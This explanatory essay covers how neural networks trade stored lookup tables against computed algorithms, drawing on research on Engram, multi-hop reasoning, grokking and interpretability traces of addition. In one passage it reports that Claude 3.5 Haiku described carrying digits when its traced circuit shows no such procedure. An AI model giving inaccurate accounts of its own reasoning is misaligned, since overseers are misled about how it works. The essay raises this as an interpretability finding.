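Engram, the lookup table that Cheng and colleagues added to a transformer, separates storage from time by design. The model uses the last two or three tokens of the text as the address. It first merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. That still leaves nearly 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own entry.

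A fixed formula, called a hash, therefore turns each sequence into an entry number, and many sequences share an entry. To limit the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight tables with different formulas and joins the eight results. Two phrases that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in the others. The network then compares the retrieved numbers with its own state at that point and multiplies them by a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved numbers don't fit the context, this value is close to 0 and the lookup has almost no effect. In tests, the value was high at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

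Because each entry's address in the table depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the entries before the network uses them. A 100-billion-parameter table stored in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 percent.

Cheng and colleagues divided the idle parameters between the table and the experts. Prediction error was lowest with 20 to 25 percent of them in the table, and it rose fairly slowly as that share increased. A model with 60 percent in the table did about as well as one with no table. Above 60 percent, the model has too few experts to process what it retrieves.

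Cheng and colleagues held both time and space constant across this U-shaped curve and varied how the network finds its stored numbers, so the curve doesn't show a tradeoff between the two. The network computes which experts to use, while the text alone determines which table entries it uses. The model without a table was using its resources poorly, since another arrangement of the same resources did better.

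In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues added storage without adding computation. They attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a fixed model with 3 billion, and the prediction error fell steadily as the table grew. *Lngram* (2026), which builds a similar memory from the network's internal states, found that most of the benefit came from patterns of two or three items.

### Why reasoning improved

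The larger model with a table had 26.7 billion parameters, as did the model without one. Their scores were:

| Test | Without table | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.6 | 67.8 | 0.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
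| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The MMLU gain of 3.4 in the paper's abstract matches the result for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. Gains vary so much within each group that whether reasoning improved more than knowledge depends partly on the choice of tests. Surprisingly, though, a lookup table barely improved PopQA scores but added five points on BBH.

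The small gains on plain facts make sense because the table's parameters were taken from experts, which also store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stores only 1.3 times fewer bits per parameter than an ordinary model, so moving parameters from experts to a table adds little room for facts.

The table does change where the model stores facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off after training, the model kept only 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, but 93 percent on C3, a reading test whose answers are in the text provided. Adding the table had raised the TriviaQA score by only 1.9 points, so during training the model had stored in the table much of what it would otherwise have stored in its experts.

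According to Cheng and colleagues, the table helps with reasoning because it saves layers. In an ordinary model, the internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and the right person only at the sixth. A single table lookup can replace this work. When they compared the internal states of models with and without the table, layer 5 of the model with it most resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

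That comparison used only the final tokens of names, where a table of phrases should help most, so the saving is probably smaller elsewhere. Similar internal states also don't prove that later layers use the extra steps. The best position for the table does fit the explanation, however. In a smaller 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best at the second layer and helped less the deeper they placed it, by which point the network had already done more of the work itself.

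In September, DeepSeek used the method in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tables with 196 billion parameters in total, which the model looks up using the last two, three and four tokens. For each token, it reads 48 entries of 256 numbers. That is about one in 16 million of the stored parameters, a smaller share than the one product in a million that Herwart's reader needed.

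Such a table can store an answer only if the address determines it. If a tokenizer treats every three-digit number as one token, then "423 × 577 =" is four tokens long, and a table addressed by four tokens could in principle hold a separate entry for each of the million products. With six-digit numbers, the last four tokens contain none of the first number. All million products with the same second number would share one address, and the layers above would have to do the multiplication.

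## Whether training favours tables

A network can often represent the same task as either a table or an algorithm. Which one it learns depends on *gradient descent*, the usual training procedure. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps, so it can fail to find a solution even when the network is easily large enough to represent it.

*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) proves that however large the training set is, some network memorizes it and still does badly on new inputs. If trained networks usually do better, the reason must be how training selects among the networks that fit the training set.

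### The case for a push toward tables

Large networks have parameters to spare, but their layers limit the number of serial steps. The basic training objective measures only how well the outputs match the examples, so leaving parameters unused doesn't improve the score. A network that has stored ten thousand products gets the same score as one that multiplies, if their outputs are the same.

Tables also suit training by small improvements, because a half-filled table gives half of the answers, while half of a multiplication procedure may give none. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) compared the two by attaching either a trainable lookup table or an arithmetic circuit to a very small network, which had to learn to route its inputs and outputs correctly. With the table, the network reached perfect accuracy in its first pass through the data. Training with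 the circuit was harder, so the paper suggests training with the table and then swapping in the circuit.

### Memory in exchange for search

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) give a mathematical reason why a system short of time should store more. They consider tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof. A solver can always succeed at these by trying candidates until one passes, so learning only saves time.

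Suppose the solver tries likelier candidates first, and gives the correct solution h a probability of 2⁻³⁰. It then needs about 2³⁰ tries, or a billion. If training on data D raises that probability to 2⁻¹⁰, it needs about a thousand. The data have supplied 20 bits of information about the solution and made the search about a million times faster. In general,

log₂ (speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution.

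The same equation gives the minimum information a solver must store to finish within a time limit. If a task takes L steps without training and the limit is T steps, the solver must store at least log₂(L/T) bits about the solution. Halving the limit adds one bit. With no limit, the solver needs no stored information, because it can search for as long as it needs. Achille and Soatto call a system with this much time a "savant", since it can get perfect scores without learning anything.

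They also estimate what happens when memory is scarce. They assume that the data refer to an endless stock of facts, a few of them common and most of them rare. For a solution of T steps and a memory of M bits, the logarithm of the speed-up is then, ignoring constants,

T^β − T/M^(1/β − 1),

where β describes how often rare facts come up. For natural language β is about 0.8, which makes the exponent of M about 0.25. Halving the shortfall from the best possible value therefore takes 16 times as much memory.

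This supports the idea that training favours storage, but not necessarily that it favours tables. If a million tasks each require 30 bits and their solutions have nothing in common, the solver has to store 30 million bits, and its storage grows with the number of tasks. If one 30-bit trick works for all of them, the solver can store it once.

The equation also counts only the time spent guessing which solution to try. Someone who knows schoolbook multiplication has nothing to guess but still has to carry out the steps. Achille and Soatto treat the time those steps take separately and less formally. They suggest that a model which often computes Fourier transforms, a standard operation in signal processing, should build the whole computation into its weights and do it in one step, much as chip designers use extra area for complex instructions. That would be a parallel algorithm. But they also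 describe an animal that memorizes how fast feathers and other objects fall because working it out from physics would take too long, and those case-by-case rules are close to a table.

### Searching during training or afterwards

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a model that itself searches. Training is a search through possible parameter settings. It can find good responses in advance and leave the model with a collection of tuned rules, or it can produce a model that searches for a good response each time it runs.

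Their toy model measures search in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N situations, each of which requires a completely different response. Building a model that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total.

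Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a model that can do 10 bits of search uses 500 of them. With ten situations, precomputing everything gives each one 100 bits, while building the searching model gives each one 50 + 10 = 60. With a thousand situations, the figures are 1 and 10.5. The searching model is better once N exceeds f(x)/x, which here is 500/10 = 50. This resembles the break-even point for a printed multiplication table, except that a wider variety of questions now makes precomputation less worthwhile.

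Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a penalty on running time favours precomputed rules, while a penalty on description length favours search at run time. A fixed number of layers acts like a severe time penalty because it caps x. Memory that persists between steps relaxes the cap, and chain of thought provides such memory. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that small improvements may not easily produce a search procedure, since much of it may have to be in place before it helps.

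The choice is between a long list of responses and a search only if every situation needs a completely different response. When situations have something in common, training can instead find a short rule once, and the network can use it everywhere.

### What each extra hop costs

The best experimental evidence that training pushes models toward tables comes from questions that chain several facts. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", a model has to find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher. Each lookup is called a *hop*. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design to answer such questions in a single forward pass, without writing down the people in between.

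The larger dataset had 500 invented people in five groups of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", linked each person to randomly chosen people in the next group. The training data included all the individual facts and a sample of the questions, and the test used questions left out of training.

Each question starts from one of the 100 people in the bottom group, so there are 40,000 possible questions with two hops, 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. With 20,000 training questions, the models answered 99.9 percent of new two-hop questions correctly, but only 2.5 percent of three-hop and 2.0 percent of four-hop ones. It took 200,000 training questions to reach 94.6 percent on three hops and 2 million to reach 100 percent on four. With 1 million, four-hop accuracy was 6.3 percent.

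Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, though three values of k and a coarse set of training sizes aren't enough to establish the shape of the curve. The pattern was similar with 250 people and ten relations, where three hops took 5 times as much data as two hops, and four hops took 20 times as much. Increasing model size to as many as 770 million parameters didn't remove the problem.

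The number of possible combinations seems responsible, rather than the number of facts in each chain. When each of the first two hops had only one possible relation, the models learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

Training first on two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, also cut the number of examples needed to learn four-hop questions from 2 million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only modestly. In the staged training, the model first built the early lookups and then added the later ones.

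*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses a related task theoretically, in which a model applies k functions on a set of N items, one after another. A transformer with about log k layers can represent the solution. But if a learner relies on statistical averages over the examples, has a polynomial amount of computation and sees only the final answers, the number of examples it needs grows like N raised to a power proportional to k. A curriculum that doubles the number of functions applied at each stage reduces the number of examples to a polynomial in N and k. The network has enough layers with or without the curriculum, so the difficulty is in finding the solution during training.

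The successful models learned to look up one fact after another. Yao and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state with states from other questions and measured the effect on the answer. Replacing the first intermediate person affected the answer most in the first layer, the second in the second and third layers, and later people in deeper layers.

The models also had room for a complete table of answers. Each answer is one of 100 people, which takes about 6.6 bits to store, so all 16 million four-hop answers take about 106 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a GPT-2 model with about 120 million parameters could hold roughly 240 million bits. Given enough examples, training still produced a chain of lookups instead of a table.

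The paper's other headline result, that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, is weaker than it sounds. Yao and colleagues prove that in the worst case

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

for a transformer with L layers, numbers of p bits, width d and H attention heads, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in question. For 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem would therefore demand a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. Wide networks can combine functions in far fewer layers than there are hops, so the steady march through the layers shows how these models solved the task, not how every model must.

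### When a table becomes expensive

Training often includes *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, so large parameters help only if they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. This penalty can be larger for a table than for an algorithm, even though it doesn't measure how many bits are stored.

The clearest case is *grokking*, which Power and colleagues discovered in 2021. A network first gets every training example right but almost every new one wrong. Much later, after further training on the same examples, it gets the new ones right too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this by the efficiency of two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes the examples and one that generalizes.

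Once a network answers every training example correctly, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by raising the scores of the correct answers. This requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Weight decay therefore favours the more *efficient* mechanism, which produces a given score with smaller parameters.

A memorizing mechanism's parameters must grow with the training set because it has to store every new example, while a generalizing mechanism already gets new examples right and needs no change. Memorizing is more efficient for a handful of examples, but generalizing is more efficient beyond some critical number. If the generalizing mechanism also takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later.

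Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They studied pure memorization by training one-layer transformers on random answers. For the general rule, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric method networks are known to learn for this task accounted for over 95 percent of the size of their outputs. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters to produce the same scores, but the generalizing networks did not.

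The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. The researchers took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. A table had replaced the working algorithm, because for so few examples the table incurred a smaller weight decay penalty. The threshold was the same at different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since changing the strength scales the penalties on the table and the algorithm equally.

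Near the threshold, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83 percent. This result supports the least secure of the predictions, because the theory allows mixtures of the two mechanisms but does not require them. Still, Varma and colleagues know of no other explanation of grokking that predicted such surprising results in advance.

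An explanation based on weight decay is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar effect, which would make weight decay one of several pressures toward efficient mechanisms. They also warn that modular addition is unusually simple, with one efficient general rule, one inefficient table and nothing in between. Language involves many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and learning speed.

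### Facts stored as a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks can store even arbitrary facts in a form other than a lookup table. Such facts would seem the most likely to be stored in tables, because no rule predicts them.

Models were trained on a star-shaped network of links, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central point. The training data included every link individually, along with some examples that gave the far end of a path as input and the route to it from the centre as output. In the hardest version of the task, the models had to name only the first point on that route.

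With a plain table of links, finding the first point on a path means starting from the far end and repeatedly looking up the previous point. The model gets feedback only on its final answer, so the training needed should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yet models trained on 75 percent of the paths found the first point on the remaining paths with up to 100 percent accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 points. Some of the paths were ten steps long.

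The models could do this because they had learned to represent points on the same path by similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. To find the start of a route, a model could pick the neighbour of the centre whose embedding best matched that of the far end, which takes one comparison instead of ten lookups. The models failed when their embeddings were frozen at random values.

The map also appeared in models that had seen only individual links, so training on routes did not cause it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues then ruled out the usual explanations. The same architectures could store a plain table when the embeddings were frozen. On small graphs, gradient descent found the table in two steps and the map in about a hundred. For sparse graphs such as the star, the table took at most twice as many bits as the map, and in some versions no more. The map appeared even without weight decay.

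In this case, training produced the map, although it was slower to find than the table and hardly any smaller. For a very simple two-layer network, the paper traces the map to gradient descent's tendency to emphasize the broadest patterns of connection in the data. The paper leaves open why deeper models learn the map rather than a table, which they can also represent.

This is evidence against the plain lookup table, but only partly against table-like storage. The map still needs an embedding for every point, so its size grows with the number of facts, but it also holds information about pairs of points that never appeared together. The star suits a map unusually well, because points on the same path can be placed near each other. Twenty random relations among 500 people can't be arranged this way, which is probably why Yao and colleagues' models needed so many examples.

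### The same layers or new ones

If an algorithm repeats one step, a looped transformer has to learn that step only once, while an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in each of several layers. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for training. Each prompt listed, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle through 16 points, and the model had to output the point a given number of steps after a starting point.

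One experiment compared a block of four layers run eight times with a stack of 32 separate layers. Both apply 32 layers in sequence, but the loop has 3.22 million parameters and the stack has 25.72 million. The table gives the number of training runs that solved the task for every distance from 1 to 15. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

| Training | 4 layers, run 8 times | 32 separate layers |
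|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The second row shows that much of the gap in the first came from the learning rate. The stack can represent a solution and gradient descent can find it, but under narrower conditions than for the loops. The loops also had a different initialization and received a marker for each pass, so shared layers weren't the only difference. With 32 points in the cycle, the stack never got past the first step in three runs. One of three loops reached six steps, and the other two did no better than the stack.

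Depth also mattered, since no model, looped or not, solved the task with eight or fewer layers applied in total. With enough depth, the looped models usually advanced about one step per pass, or several when they had fewer passes than steps. By contrast, on four-step questions, Sesodia and colleagues couldn't read any of the later points from the internal state of the stack that succeeded at the lower learning rate for the first 25 layers. All four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

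In the failed runs, gradient descent found no working solution, not even a table. Memorizing prompts could not have worked, because there are about 1.3 trillion different cycles through 16 points and each model saw only 12 million prompts in training. A limit on serial steps doesn't push a network toward a table if the network can't learn the table either.

### A network made of tables

Memorization can also generalize if the tables are small enough. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built a network entirely out of lookup tables and trained it without gradient descent. The task was to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images of 784 black or white pixels. A single table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, and 60,000 training images would leave nearly all of them empty.

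The network instead had five layers of 1,024 small tables and one final table. Each table read eight randomly chosen pixels, or eight outputs of the layer before, so it had 256 rows, one for each possible pattern of inputs. Each row stored the answer that was more common among the training images with that pattern. The network got 89 percent of the training images right and 87 percent of the new ones.

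Chatterjee then varied the size of the tables, and repeated the experiment with the training answers shuffled at random:

| Inputs per table | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Training accuracy, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

With 12 inputs, a table has 4,096 rows, so 60,000 images provide about 15 examples per row. With 16 inputs, the table has more rows than there are images. The network can then memorize almost anything, but learns little that carries over to new images.

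At its best, Chatterjee's network scored well below the 98 percent of an ordinary convolutional network. But although it only memorizes, it fits real data more easily than random data. This undermines a common argument, in which researchers took the same difference in other networks as a sign that those networks don't memorize real data.

Later work has made such networks much more accurate by using gradient descent for the learning. *ResoLUT* (2026) converts a trained, standard deep image network into layers of lookup tables. The converted network classifies 95.66 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and 53.69 percent on the much harder ImageNet. The tables come close to the original network's accuracy when they are converted from it rather than trained from scratch, so small tables can represent a good solution that training them directly tends to miss.

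### Which outcome to expect

For data with no pattern, such as random labels, storage has to grow with the number of examples regardless of the training method. The other conditions matter only when a shorter solution exists.

Data coverage then has the largest effect. A memorizing mechanism needs more resources with every example and a general one doesn't, so the critical point should depend on the number of examples rather than on the fraction of possible inputs. For modular addition, it lies somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs, or 12 percent. In the multi-hop experiments, the successful models had seen a quarter of the three-hop questions but only an eighth of the four-hop ones. A larger task therefore needs more examples, but they can make up a smaller share of the possible inputs. Very small tasks may never reach the critical point, in which case a table would be the more efficient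 solution even with complete data.

More depth helps only until the network is deep enough to run the algorithm. A shallower network can't learn the algorithm from any amount of data, so it has to use a wider parallel method, store what answers it can, or fail. Extra depth also can't replace width in general. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* proves that the width a memorizing network needs to generalize grows with the number of coordinates in the data, so the very narrow, deep networks that memorize with the fewest parameters generalize badly on some data.

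*Regularization*, which includes penalties such as weight decay, favours whichever mechanism has the lowest penalty among those that training has found. It can't select an algorithm that gradient descent hasn't reached, so a curriculum can matter more than the penalty. A tight limit on total size has a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training on a single long maze. If the pressure towards a short description is strong enough, training may produce a program that solves all mazes, because a list of turns for that one maze takes more space.

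*Weight sharing* across layers favours procedures that repeat a step, but it does nothing for a list of unrelated facts.

Ordinary text covers some parts of a task much more than others. It often repeats 7 × 8 = 56 but contains very few products of six-digit numbers, so we should expect a model trained on it to use a mixture of stored answers and procedures even within arithmetic.

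## Stored answers and computed steps inside language models

Researchers can partly work out how a trained model reaches an answer by examining and altering its internal state. For each mechanism they find, we can ask how many entries it stores, how many serial steps it takes, and how both grow with the input. The best-studied case is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A complete table of these sums has 10,000 entries of 8 bits each, so at 2 bits per parameter it would take up 40,000 parameters, which any large language model has room for.

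### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, completes "36+59=". The researchers trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Its 30 million units are called *features*, and about 235 of them are active on a typical token. Many features respond to a recognizable pattern, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. They also ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see when each feature is active.

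To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the sum and finds its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

A table of last digits needs only 100 entries. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by at most 4 is enough to pick out the right sum. We could sort the numbers into 20 bands of five and store one such estimate for each pair of bands, which takes 400 entries. Together, the two tables need 500 entries, compared with 10,000 for storing every sum.

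The real circuit is less tidy. A companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, found 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in a smaller, 18-layer model. That number also depends on how the imitation divides up the computation, so it isn't a count of table entries.

The companion paper also explains why the model needs a lookup stage. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and is active if the total is positive. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together supply the same four contributions, so their combined total would also be positive, and at least one of these wrong pairs would activate the feature too. The model therefore has to read the numbers and look up partial results before it can represent the sum.

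To test the circuit, the researchers reversed individual features in the original model. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The estimate of the sum's size stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are largely separate, but altering a feature is less precise than changing an entry in a printed table.

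The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the "_9 + _9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and the model has to predict the end, minute 45. The same stored entries serve all these contexts, so the storage for addition doesn't have to grow with the number of places where the model uses it. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the model multiplies the sum instead of outputting it, which adds another serial stage.

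When asked how it had found 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace contains no such procedure, so a model's description of its method is poor evidence about its circuits.

The trace describes the imitation, which reproduces the original layers with an error of about 22 percent, and it doesn't explain why attention selects the tokens it does. The interventions on the original model are stronger evidence, but they cover only a few prompts. The systematic tests stop at 99, so they don't show what happens with longer numbers.

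### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers rather than from the steps of a calculation. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, they found that a number's representation combines a position along a line with positions on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that numbers which differ by the period share the same position. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles:

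| Period of the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it. On the smallest circle they are on opposite sides.

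This representation takes nine coordinates per number, one for the line and two for each circle, or 900 in total for the numbers from 0 to 99. It needs an entry for each number but not for each pair of numbers. GPT-J does the addition in stages. Attention moves the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 combine them, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an answer. *All for One* (2025) found a similar order in a range of mental arithmetic tasks, where the main computation happens late and only at the last token.

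To check that GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal state for the first number with a reconstruction from the nine coordinates. The reconstruction had 86 percent of the full state's effect on the answer. For multiplying by 1.5, it had only 66 percent, and a generic summary of the same size did better. So the circles explain addition well but miss something the model uses for other operations. GPT-J gets 80.5 percent of the two-digit sums right, while Llama gets 98 percent.

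Periodic patterns alone don't establish such a mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, but a linear classifier can recover a number's remainder from only some of these systems.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. For a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in the same way as an ordinary sum, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though the months form a circle in its representations, which might suggest that it would add around the circle with a period of 12. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the internal state from the question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Even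 among month questions that the model got wrong, this procedure recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, so the error was often in converting the sum to a month.

The model uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer, over 99 percent of them, lowered accuracy only to 86 percent. Separate tables for the months, weekdays and hours tested would need 1,538 entries on top of the 10,000 for addition.

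This confirms the account based on circles and makes it more specific. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum for that period. There are only 28 neurons, too few for each to be one entry in a last-digit table, which has 100 entries. "Lookup table" is therefore a poor description of even the last-digit step in Llama.

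It may still be a good description of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model. Anthropic's companion paper describes the two accounts as complementary, because both combine a rough size with exact remainders, but some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, don't fit on circles. The Llama account also has gaps. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues may have missed neurons with longer periods. The plain-language summary *a geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

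### Longer numbers

Combining a last digit with a rough total works well for two digits but scales badly if both parts are tables. The estimate still has to be within 4 of the true sum, so the number of bands grows tenfold with each digit. A table for each decimal place, with 200 entries for two digits and a possible carry, grows far more slowly:

| Digits in each number | Complete table | Last digit and rough total | One table per place |
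|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 40,100 | 600 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2,000 |

Evidence suggests that models split longer numbers by place value. *Close enough?* (Baeumel et al., 2026) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per forward pass, from left to right, so it must account for the carry into each place before writing any of the digits to the right.

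In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The tens and units together equal 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the total from the lower columns, which they call the *carry potential*, with some random error, and then rounds it down.

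The model got 86 percent of the digits right overall, and its mistakes fit this account. They are mostly off by one and cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. The best fit is an error in the carry potential with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With an error of that size, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at a potential of 1.51, but would get it wrong about a third of the time at 0.98.

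When adding three numbers, each column sums to between 0 and 27 and the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2, so a table of 84 entries is enough to find the digit in any place. A complete table for three ten-digit numbers would need 10³⁰ entries. The number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the length of the answer, but precision has to improve with length. In the earlier example of 4,738 + 5,264, the carry potential at the thousands place is 1.002. With an error of 0.05, the model would miss that carry almost half the time, and each further 9 in the row of column sums would require ten times more precision. An exact carry-lookahead circuit, the parallel algorithm described earlier, doesn't need this extra precision.

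Wen and colleagues read the column sum and the carry from the model's final layer with *probes*, small classifiers trained on its internal states. Computing digits from the two probes gave 86.7 percent accuracy. Using the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent, so the carry probe was the less accurate of the two. Because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, the researchers also pushed the internal state along the direction associated with the carry. This changed the digit, and smaller pushes were enough near a threshold. They don't trace how the earlier layers compute the carry potential, and most of the analysis concerns addition with one digit per token.

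Transformers can learn more systematic methods when their training requires it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuit for both operations. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers represents the carry explicitly if the numbers are suitably formatted. The paper attributes large models' looser methods to training data that never required them to learn a systematic carry.

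### Facts with nothing in between

An intermediate result in addition is useful for many inputs. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 two-digit sums end in 5. But knowing which sport one athlete plays hardly helps to predict which sport another plays.

*Fact Finding*, a 2023 study from Google DeepMind, tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The researchers narrowed the lookup to five layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, but couldn't find out how those neurons produce the answers. They argued that pure memorization may have no such explanation.

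The argument depends on two kinds of property. A *microfeature* identifies one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is LeBron James". A *macrofeature* is shared by many examples, such as "the first name is George". In pure memorization, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps predict the answer, because the model could otherwise use it to make good guesses about new examples. The intermediate states can therefore only be mixtures of microfeatures, such as three parts LeBron James to one part Aaron Judge. A list of what every neuron does for every athlete would describe the network completely, but only as a larger lookup table.

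If the set of inputs is finite, we can describe any network, even one that adds, by listing the inputs that activate each neuron. But an adding neuron's list has a short summary, such as "active when the sum is odd", unlike the list for a neuron that stores arbitrary facts. This argument assumes an ideal case. Athletes' names give some hints about which sports they play, and the researchers treat many real tasks as memorization with rules of thumb, just as adding "s" gives most English plurals but "children" has to be stored separately.

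Later traces fit the argument. In Anthropic's companion paper, features for Michael Jordan and for sport lead to features for discussions of basketball, which lead to the word "basketball". The intermediate features are meaningful, but they already contain the answer, and the trace shows no smaller steps between Jordan's name and basketball.

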